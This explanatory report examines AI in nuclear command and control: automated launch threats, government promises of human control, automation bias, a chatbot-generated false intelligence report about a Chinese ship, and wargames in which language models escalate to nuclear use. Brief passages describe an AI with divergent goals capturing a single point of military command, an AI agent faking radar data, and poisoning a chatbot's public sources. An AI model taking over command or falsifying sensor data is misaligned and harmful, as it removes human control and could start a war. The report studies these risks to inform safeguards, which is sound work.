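Schwartz and Horowitz recruited 800 members of the public for the first experiment, in September 2023. About half read the automated version of the threat, and the rest read the other version. Those who read the automated version rated the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons if NATO crossed the line 12.3 percentage points higher than the others did. Twenty percent of them strongly opposed crossing it, compared with 10.9% of the others. But the automated version included a sentence stressing that a computer,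 rather than Putin, would make the final decision. This may have exaggerated the difference, since a real system might well let a person override the computer.

Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentence for the second experiment, with about 1,060 people in February 2024, and for the third, with 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. Each MP read both forms of the threat, in random order. They report that automation made the public over 13 percentage points more likely to believe Russia would use nuclear weapons. It made MPs nine percentage points more likely to support backing down, or about ten of the 117.

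However, the MPs did not on average find the automated threat more believable. This counts against the steering-wheel theory, in which automation works by making the threat believable. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates because the technology is new and nobody can bargain with a computer. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it.

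A leader could also get some of the deterrent effect by making an explicit threat, without building anything. In the first experiment, support for crossing Putin's line fell from 54% to 45% when his threat was explicit, averaged over both forms of threat. Explicit threats also made the public more willing to raise defense spending, so the state making them might soon face a better-armed opponent.

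Schwartz and Horowitz concede that an automated system could malfunction or be hacked, and that its owners might trust it too much. They compare such a system to the software that contributed to the fatal crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019. They add that a system based on machine learning would be harder to understand than one with fixed rules, such as Perimeter. They expect most leaders to reject automated launch, and they advise NATO countries to reject it. Members of the public thought the automated system was more likely to launch by accident, but the MPs did not, even though politicians would have to judge such a risk.

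A system's danger depends largely on what triggers it. Perimeter was designed to act only after a nuclear explosion, while the imaginary Russian system would respond to conventional missiles and aircraft, which would be common in a war over Estonia. Suppose its sensors made one serious mistake every ten years. Over a six-month standoff, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 5%, and there would be nobody like Petrov to dismiss it. The error rate would probably be higher in wartime, when there would be more for sensors to misidentify.

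### Whether any leader would give up the decision

Peter W. Singer, who writes about military technology, argued in AI Frontiers in June 2026 that governments will almost certainly never delegate a nuclear launch to AI. His reasons are the lack of training data, the ease of deceiving AI systems, the law, and the self-interest of politicians.

He is right that there is no data on fighting nuclear wars for an AI to learn from. This is a serious problem for neural networks, which learn from examples. But Messmer distinguishes them from rules-based systems, which follow a fixed logic and give consistent results. Perimeter needed sensors and a few conditions, and it did not have to learn from past wars. The lack of data is a good reason not to ask a language model whether to launch, but it would not stop a government from building another Perimeter.

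Singer's point about deception applies more widely. An enemy might steer an AI's decision by manipulating the data it receives, and engineers have found this very hard to prevent. Fixed rules do not solve the problem, because a rule-based system responds to a false reading exactly as it does to a true one. Delegating launch authority would therefore be dangerous, but leaders sometimes accept danger when they think the alternative is worse, as the Soviet leadership did.

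Singer's remaining argument, and the one he relies on most, is leaders' self-interest. He argues that politicians are too confident in their own judgment to hand over the most important decision of their lives. He expects a democratic leader who proposed this to lose office, since only 3% of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". He expects authoritarian leaders to be even less willing. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission can order a launch, and a study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for nuclear decisions.

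American officials' behavior supports him. McGuire recalls in ChinaTalk that when he proposed a US promise in 2021 not to let AI make nuclear decisions, Pentagon officials found the idea weird and asked why anyone would do that. Scharre and Depp report in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026) that putting AI into nuclear operations is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis.

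The argument is much weaker for a regime that expects its enemy to strike first. A dictator who thinks he may die in the first minutes of a war might not get to decide whether to retaliate, so he does not give up that decision by automating it. He can keep full control while he is alive and have the machine take over only after he dies. He also gains some protection if his enemies know about the system, since killing him would no longer prevent a nuclear response.

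North Korea's 2022 law on nuclear forces calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. The law does not specify whether a machine or an officer with advance orders would launch the strike, though Narang's hypothesis that North Korea would hand over control early in a crisis suggests that an officer would. Even so, by putting automatic retaliation into law, North Korea has accepted much of the principle that Singer expects every leader to reject.

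AI could make more states afraid of a first strike. McGuire doubts the United States can count on hiding its submarines over the next five to ten years, because AI will be able to pick out faint signals in data from satellites and undersea sensors. Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official who spoke on the same podcast, does not think this is close. Su and colleagues report that researchers at Tsinghua University have described growing worry in China and Russia that better tracking of mobile missile launchers will threaten the two countries' ability to retaliate.

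Singer is probably right about the United States and China in the near future. The Soviet case partly supports him, since even leaders frightened enough to build Perimeter left the launch to a person. But they let a machine control when that person would have the authority, and another frightened government might give a machine at least that much control.

Delegation could also happen in smaller steps. In ChinaTalk, Vaddi imagines a president who approves a single plan of attack, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike their targets without further approval. No American nuclear weapon can do this now. McGuire expects that once a nuclear war has begun, AI will make many of the decisions, possibly including some about using more weapons. Both men insist that a human must make the first decision, but the president might have little control over later ones.

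### What governments have promised

Singer also relies on American law and on what Joe Biden and Xi Jinping said in November 2024, but both are weaker than he suggests.

The law is the U.S. Congress's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defense act for fiscal 2025. It opens with a "sense of Congress", which is an opinion without legal force. Congress then declares it to be US policy that the use of AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". It names three areas of concern:

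- "the functionality of weapons systems"
- "the validation of communications from command authorities"
- "the principle of requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on using nuclear weapons

The section includes no ban, penalty or limit on spending. A 2023 bill in Congress would have barred the use of federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system. Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop Section 1638, says in its announcement, *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*, that the section ensures final authorization stays "firmly under human control", but the section uses the word "should", which cannot ensure that.

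Vaddi thinks the section's phrase "positive human actions" covers commanders who carry out an order as well as the president who gives it. If so, autonomous weapons that chose their own nuclear targets would violate US policy even if the president had approved the attack.

In its 2022 *Nuclear Posture Review*, a statement of US nuclear policy, the Biden administration had made a more explicit promise to keep a human in the loop for every step that is "critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the promise to some of the work before a decision, such as assessing a warning. Any later administration can replace the document, but according to Vaddi, a Pentagon spokesperson has since said that the policy on decisions to use nuclear weapons has not changed.

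At their meeting, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and stressed "the need to consider carefully the potential risks" of AI. AI Frontiers describes this as an agreement that AI should never have the authority to initiate a launch, but Vaddi, whose government sought the statement for about two years, says he "wouldn't call it an agreement". The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting containing the same sentence on human control, but neither signed anything. The sentence does not cover early warning or the steps after a launch decision.

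Britain and France made their commitment with the United States in a 2022 working paper for a conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The paper calls for human control over actions "critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". In 2024 the three countries and Pakistan endorsed an international blueprint on military AI that includes human control of nuclear decisions. Neither document is legally binding.

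Russia has made no comparable official commitment, according to Su and colleagues. They quote the commander of its land-based missile forces, Sergei Karakaev, who said in December 2024 that replacing a human in the decision to use nuclear weapons was "currently impractical". He thought the weapons needed "constant human attention" because of their power, and that engineers had not yet fully worked out even the AI his forces were introducing for routine tasks. His judgment is about today's technology, so it could change as the technology improves. India, Israel and North Korea have not taken a clear official position either.

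### Why the promises are hard to check

Schwartz and Horowitz conclude that compliance with a ban on automated launch would be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, to verify. Inspectors can count missile silos and satellites can photograph them, but whether a launch system waits for a person's approval may depend on a single software setting. No government would let an enemy examine that software, for fear of revealing a weakness. Even if inspectors watched officers approve a simulated launch, the government could turn on an automatic mode after they left.

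It is also unclear what counts as breaking the promise. Su and colleagues find that states have not defined "human control" or agreed on which actions it covers. One government might require an officer to approve each launch, while another lets the machine proceed unless an officer stops it within 20 seconds. Both could say a human was in control. Even an officer who must approve each launch may simply agree with the computer, and Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, warns against being reassured just because a person is present.

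The difficulty of checking matters less for some kinds of cheating than for others. A state that wanted to frighten its enemies with an automated system would have to tell them about it, thereby announcing that it had broken its promise. It might be bluffing, and its enemies would be no more able to inspect the system than to verify the promise. A state that only wanted revenge if its leaders died could keep its system secret. A secret system would be the most dangerous kind in a crisis, because other governments would not know which of their actions might trigger it.

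Schwartz and Horowitz nevertheless favor a binding treaty, backed by domestic laws, because cheating would then carry greater consequences. They also suggest threatening sanctions against states that build such systems. To make automation less tempting, they recommend that nuclear states strengthen their ability to retaliate after a first strike, though a rival might see this as a threat.

Governments could start by reviewing their own systems. NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) calls for every nuclear-armed state to examine how AI might cause its safeguards to fail. Such a review can find faults without giving secrets to an enemy, but it can reassure other states only if they trust the government doing it. Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for cooperative security agreements that turn the principle of human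 control into operational safeguards.

Some governments without nuclear weapons object to the principle of promising human control over nuclear weapons. Their officials have argued in private that such a promise could make a human decision to use the weapons seem legitimate, according to Su and colleagues. The United States left nuclear decisions out of the update to its 2023 declaration on military AI because of such objections.

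### One point that controls the whole force

If a state automated its launch decision, that would also change what a hacker could achieve. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026), which the research organization Forethought published in October, explains why most clearly, though it is mainly about armies of autonomous weapons, such as drones.

Orders in an army pass down through many people, who each make them more specific. Soldiers usually obey, but they can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it if it is clearly illegal. A corrupt or mistaken order may therefore stop on the way down. Torges argues that if perfectly obedient machines replace these people, control eventually rests at a single point at the top. Anyone who captured that point would control the whole force, whether a foreign hacker, an insider staging a coup, or the AI itself if its goals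 differ from those of its makers.

The danger begins well before machines replace every soldier, because it depends on how few people or computers control a decisive share of the force. An attacker can compromise a handful of computers much more easily than a thousand officers.

Torges looks for remedies in nuclear command because a few people there have long controlled enormous destructive power. He groups its safeguards into three types. "Integrity of command" means that weapons respond only to genuine orders, for example through authentication codes. "Containment" limits how much of the force an intruder can reach from any one point. "Soundness of command" checks the person at the top by requiring a second person's consent or allowing subordinates to refuse an illegal order.

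An automated launch system would remove much of the third type from the nuclear forces themselves. In the earlier invented example of a forged launch order, crews had a 5% chance of acting on an order that passed every other check. If a machine acted on every such order, launches would increase twentyfold, from 4.5 to 90 per 100,000 attempts, even if the attacker's hacking skills stayed the same.

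A system that launches on sensor data could be even easier to exploit, because an attacker might not need to forge an order. In the Estonian scenario, false signs of NATO aircraft would be enough. An outsider who wanted a war between Russia and NATO could try to create them. An AI agent that had broken into a radar network for some other purpose could also create them by altering the network's data. Perimeter would have been a harder target, because an attacker would have had to imitate a nuclear explosion on several kinds of sensor, cut the link to the leadership, and still rely on the official in the bunker to launch.

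A government could limit the damage from a mistake or a hack by connecting the automatic system to only a few missiles. But those few might not survive a first strike or be enough to deter one, and a state that automates out of fear has a strong reason to connect more.

Torges expects commanders to support integrity and containment, which protect their control, and to resist checks on their own orders. This is a particular problem in a regime that automates launch decisions because its leader fears that officers might refuse his orders. Replacing those officers would remove people who might have refused a hacker's order.

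## Relying on AI for nuclear warning and advice

AI can shape launch decisions even when a government requires humans to make all of them. Decision-support software gathers, ranks or interprets information for the person who decides. If such software reports that a rival is moving its warheads, the President makes the final choice, but he may know about the situation only through the software. Watson (2026) points out in *Algorithmic Speed and the Future of Lethality* that commanders can keep all their formal authority while algorithms influence which signals they notice and which responses look feasible in the time they have. This kind of delegation needs no law or order, and it can grow gradually as a government adopts more useful tools.

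### Where AI is entering nuclear work

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which summarizes a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, lists eight kinds of nuclear work where AI could be used: weapons research, monitoring (including early warning), advising decision-makers, war planning, communications, maintenance, managing forces and directing forces. The participants agreed that the risks vary greatly. They thought AI might be fairly safe in research but could pose extreme risks in advising decision-makers.

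They also said that AI is already part of some NC3 components. This AI may not include language models, since the federation's workshop the year before had described "classic" rule-based software that combines early-warning data. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, also describes today's American early-warning systems as semi-automated. They detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results.

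In 2024, the defense contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the military, announced plans for AI that would combine intelligence from satellites, radar and other sources to find connections that analysts might miss. Neither project is evidence that early-warning centers use such software today.

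Strategic Command wants more AI. GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reports Admiral Richard Correll as saying that the first nation to make full and responsible use of AI for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would gain "a profound, possibly existential advantage". He also wanted the military to adopt AI in a way that preserves human judgment and reduces the risk of miscalculation. Salem's *STRATCOM* reports that he told the command's annual symposium that the Pentagon was integrating AI while it replaced its nuclear forces and modernized NC3. These remarks are good evidence of the command's aims, but weak evidence of what its staff already use for warning or planning.

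The use of language models in the rest of the military is much better documented. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's service for AI models, has about half a million "power users" (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*). Few of them can be involved with nuclear weapons. But officers who assess a missile warning combine sensor reports with intelligence, and an analyst outside nuclear command may have written that intelligence with a chatbot's help. A language model could therefore affect a nuclear decision even if NC3 itself contained none.

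### The Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed in September that the report was false and that an analyst had used AI to produce it.

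Schuler (2026), in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, sets out what CNN learned from four people familiar with the episode:

1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to the ship's manifest.
2. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence, and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which then circulated within the military.
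4. The military prepared to intercept the ship. Aircraft took off, and armed personnel got ready to board.
5. Officials took a closer look at the underlying intelligence, discovered the mistake and called off the operation.

CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. The public also does not know which chatbot the analyst used, exactly what the analyst asked, whether the analyst checked the answer, or whether the chatbot invented the components or misread a real entry in the manifest.

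The most important unknown is why officials rechecked the intelligence. If the military always does this before boarding a foreign ship, a safeguard worked, though late. If one official just happened to be suspicious, the military was lucky, and the next false report might not be caught.

Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific answered CNN's questions. Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked the government to give inspectors general unrestricted access to investigate. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

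One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war", but that is one anonymous person's judgment, and China might have responded to a boarding only with protests. The operation was conventional and had no known link to nuclear command. Still, a false claim about nuclear components brought American forces close to boarding another nuclear power's ship, without anyone breaking into a computer system.

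Outsiders could also mislead the chatbot through the public information it uses. In Panda's scenario, an anonymous account has to win human readers' trust before they believe its false evidence about warheads. A tool that searches public sources might pick up the same falsehood the day it is published and mix it with classified material, which would make it look better supported than it was.

### Why a person may not catch the error

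Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output and overlook signs that it is wrong. Keating explains that people also tend to miss problems that the machine has not flagged. The better the machine usually is, the less reason they see to check it.

A more accurate machine can therefore let more errors through. If a process makes e errors and people catch a share c of them, the number that survive is

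e × (1 − c)

Suppose analysts working by hand make 10 serious errors in every 1,000 reports, and their reviewers catch 95% of them. On average, half an error per 1,000 reports gets through. AI then cuts the errors to 2 per 1,000 reports, but reviewers who have learned to trust it catch only 50%. Now one error per 1,000 reports gets through, twice as many as before. With these invented numbers, AI would reduce the errors that get through only if reviewers still caught more than 75% of them.

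Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer who runs a wargaming program at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, told Keating that bad intelligence officers existed long before AI. They did not question where their data came from or tell colleagues how uncertain it was. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and much harder to see what it is based on.

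Keating calls the ship case a textbook example of automation bias. That may be true of the analyst, but it is less true of the officers who acted on the report, because they may not have known that a machine was involved. The report was in the familiar format, and they presumably trusted it as they would a colleague's work. Training people to be skeptical of AI would not help a reader who does not know that AI wrote the report, so the author would have to label it as AI-written.

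A person who must approve each decision may also do so without checking it properly. Keating cites the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, which reported that early in the Gaza war, Israeli soldiers often acted as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender, an AI system that selected targets, although it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. American forces struck 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran, and one strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Outdated data was probably the cause, and the role of Maven, the military's AI targeting system, is still unclear. Palantir, which makes Maven, later changed it to recheck the underlying intelligence before recommending a target.

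Nuclear early warning has better protection than either of those operations. Its officers know that false alarms happen, and they check each warning with the sensor sites and against a second kind of sensor. But AI could weaken that second check if one program interpreted both the infrared and radar data. A fault in the program could then produce two confirmations that looked independent, as shared computers did in the false alarm of 1979.

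People may also have too little time to check an AI's assessment. NTI argues that it is unclear what human control means if people rely on AI assessments, or if they need AI to keep up with events that AI has sped up. An officer who needs an hour to check the raw data may have only two minutes. He could still reject the warning, as Petrov did in 1983, but he would need some knowledge of his own that gave him reason to doubt it.

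### Language models in a simulated nuclear crisis

If officials asked a language model for advice in a crisis, they would want to know whether it leaned toward escalation. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) summarizes two earlier studies that used wargames to investigate this. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. The same year, Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China.

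Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, tested how models behave over a longer crisis, in which reputations can form. He had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns in total. The scenarios included a test of an alliance, a contest over resources and a threat to a regime's survival.

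On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They moved at the same time. The possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000, but the models were given only descriptions in words. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive one to represent an accident, and the opponent could not tell that it was accidental.

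News reports about the study widely cited a figure of 95%, which is the share of games (20 of 21) in which at least one side reached 450 or more on the scale. Payne describes this level as the use of tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in or near the battlefield. The figure does not mean that 95% of the games ended in all-out nuclear war, or that the models chose nuclear weapons on 95% of their turns. In the one exception, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without any nuclear use.

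Even "use" may be slightly too strong. The actions above 450 include a threat of strategic nuclear strikes, at 850, and a final warning, at 950. Claude justified one such threat partly because it stayed "below actual nuclear use". A side that jumped straight to a threat would therefore count toward the 95% without having fired anything. (By coincidence, a second figure in the study is also 95%: the share of games in which both sides made nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert.)

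The table shows how often each model reached three levels, as a share of the times it played a leader.

| Model | Tactical nuclear use or higher (450+) | Strategic nuclear threat or higher (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

All-out war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the program's accident rule caused it twice by escalating choices by GPT-5.2 that were already extreme. In one case, GPT-5.2 had ordered several nuclear strikes "strictly limited to military targets", and the accident turned them into all-out war.

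Eight of the available actions were concessions, and no model chose one in any game, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats usually failed, with the opponent backing down only 25% of the time after a move at the nuclear level.

GPT-5.2's behavior depended heavily on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of tactical nuclear use 17% of the time and lost every game against the other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75% of its games, and opponents that had learned to predict restraint were badly wrong.

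### Whether a game says anything about real advice

There are good reasons not to treat these results as a forecast. Payne calls the scenarios deliberately artificial and says nobody proposes to let language models make nuclear decisions. The games had winners and losers, so a model that played to win had a reason to escalate, and escalating caused no real deaths. Some instructions also encouraged boldness. In one scenario the attacker was told that "this opportunity may not come again", and the instructions described one leader as unpredictable. The models also played heads of state, whereas a decision-support tool would answer an official's questions.

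The study also had no human players for comparison. People given the same instructions might also have used nuclear weapons freely, so the study cannot show that the models were more aggressive than people would have been. Lamparth and colleagues' comparison of models with people partly fills this gap, but it tested an older generation of models in a different crisis. Newer models have also since replaced the three that Payne tested.

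So the 95% rate should not be applied to real crises. The shift in GPT-5.2's behavior under deadlines is more relevant, because a real adviser would face them too. During a missile attack, the President's staff would surely mention how few minutes he had when they asked a machine for options. A military command that had tested its software only without time pressure might conclude that the software was cautious, and learn only during an attack that it was not.

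One weakness of this reply is that Payne wrote the deadlines into particular scenarios and did not run the same scenario with and without one. As he acknowledges, something else in those scenarios may have made GPT-5.2 more aggressive. The sample is also small, because GPT-5.2 played a leader with a deadline only eight times.

Payne's other main finding is that the models treated all-out nuclear war as crossing a moral line but discussed smaller nuclear strikes mostly as a practical tool. This differs from the nuclear taboo, the strong feeling among people that using any nuclear weapon would cross such a line. He suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained leaders in 1962, or that their training texts include much Cold War writing that treats tactical weapons as usable. He also considers the possibility that the human taboo has lasted only because no crisis has tested it hard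 enough.

An AI adviser with this outlook could do harm without recommending a strike. It might list a small nuclear strike among the options in the same neutral tone as a naval blockade. Games between AI models cannot show whether officials would then be more likely to choose the strike. A better experiment would give experienced officials the same crisis with and without AI advice and measure how much the advice changed their choices. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted tests of this kind, which evaluate people and AI as a team.

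### How AI could make warning safer

The case for using AI begins with past false alarms, several of which came from technical failures. Agahi describes three ways software could help. It could use an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. It could compare the heat from a suspected launch with records of earlier launches. It could also look for odd patterns in sensor readings that suggest broken equipment, so that operators would suspect a faulty sensor before an attack.

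Using AI to reduce false alarms could have a large but limited benefit. Suppose that the chance of a real attack on any given day is one in a million, and that the warning system never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 10,000. An alarm then has only about a 1% chance of being real. If AI made false alarms ten times rarer, that chance would rise to about 9%. Staff would face far fewer dangerous moments, but ten out of eleven alarms would still be false, and staff would have less practice in doubting them.

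Comparison with earlier launches also doesn't work for a new type of missile, because there are none. Even software that identifies a missile correctly may be unable to determine what the launch means. Agahi notes that this depends on the political and military situation, which an AI system may not interpret correctly.

AI might also save time. If software assessed a warning in one minute when people needed three, the President would gain two minutes to think or telephone the other side. That gain would be lost if military planners used it to demand a faster response. One panelist at the roundtable argued that delay itself can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels gives governments time to show restraint. The Pentagon's general policy, however, as set out in its January 2026 strategy, is to adopt AI faster and aim for an "AI-first" force.

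A third possible benefit is that AI could help Strategic Command draft and check alternatives to the prepared war plans much faster, including a smaller strike or a way to wait safely. This would help a president who might otherwise see only a choice between a massive response and none. But having these options could also make a nuclear strike seem more controllable than it is, as with the "strictly limited" attack that GPT-5.2 ordered.

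The benefits are most convincing where errors are easy to notice and correct. If a program wrongly predicts that a generator will fail, a repair crew wastes an afternoon. AI is also well suited to finding flaws in NC3 software, since engineers can check each one and the work makes a break-in harder. The Federation of American Scientists suggests starting with such tasks and requiring new tests and fresh authorization before a tool moves on to more sensitive ones. Otherwise a program that the military bought to sort satellite images might gradually come to decide which images a commander sees during a crisis.

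### Fail-safe reviews that cover AI

In September 2026, NTI called for fail-safe reviews, in which independent reviewers would periodically check a country's nuclear systems, including any AI in them, for anything that could lead to a launch by accident, by misjudgment or without authority. NTI argues that older reviews could assume that systems mostly behave as designed, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that engineers can test a technology adequately. AI may undermine all three assumptions.

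The third is a particular problem with language models. Roundtable participants described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly bad at others, so success in one test is weak evidence of success in the next. The Federation of American Scientists recommends separate tests for each nuclear use, covering false alarms, manipulation by an enemy, and changes in a model's behavior over time. A review would also have to cover software updates, because a new version could behave differently from the one that passed.

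In a paper for the roundtable, Ankit Panda argues that the program the United States uses to vet everyone who works with nuclear weapons will have to expand as AI spreads into nuclear command. One of his reasons is that conversations with AI have reportedly changed some users' behavior. An officer might pass every existing check and still come to rely on a chatbot in a way examiners haven't asked about.

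Few people are qualified to carry out such reviews. NTI observes that most developers of advanced AI know little about how nuclear forces work, and that many of the people who run those forces or set their policy know little about advanced AI. Oversight of military AI is also understaffed. The Pentagon put one office in charge of overseeing responsible AI in 2022, but by February 2026 the office had filled only three of its ten positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

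The scope of a review may matter as much as its quality. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different AI systems and safety procedures, and have no single standard for verifying AI output. A review limited to certified NC3 equipment would have missed the chatbot in the Chinese ship case, because the analyst worked for a special operations command and the report circulated as ordinary intelligence.
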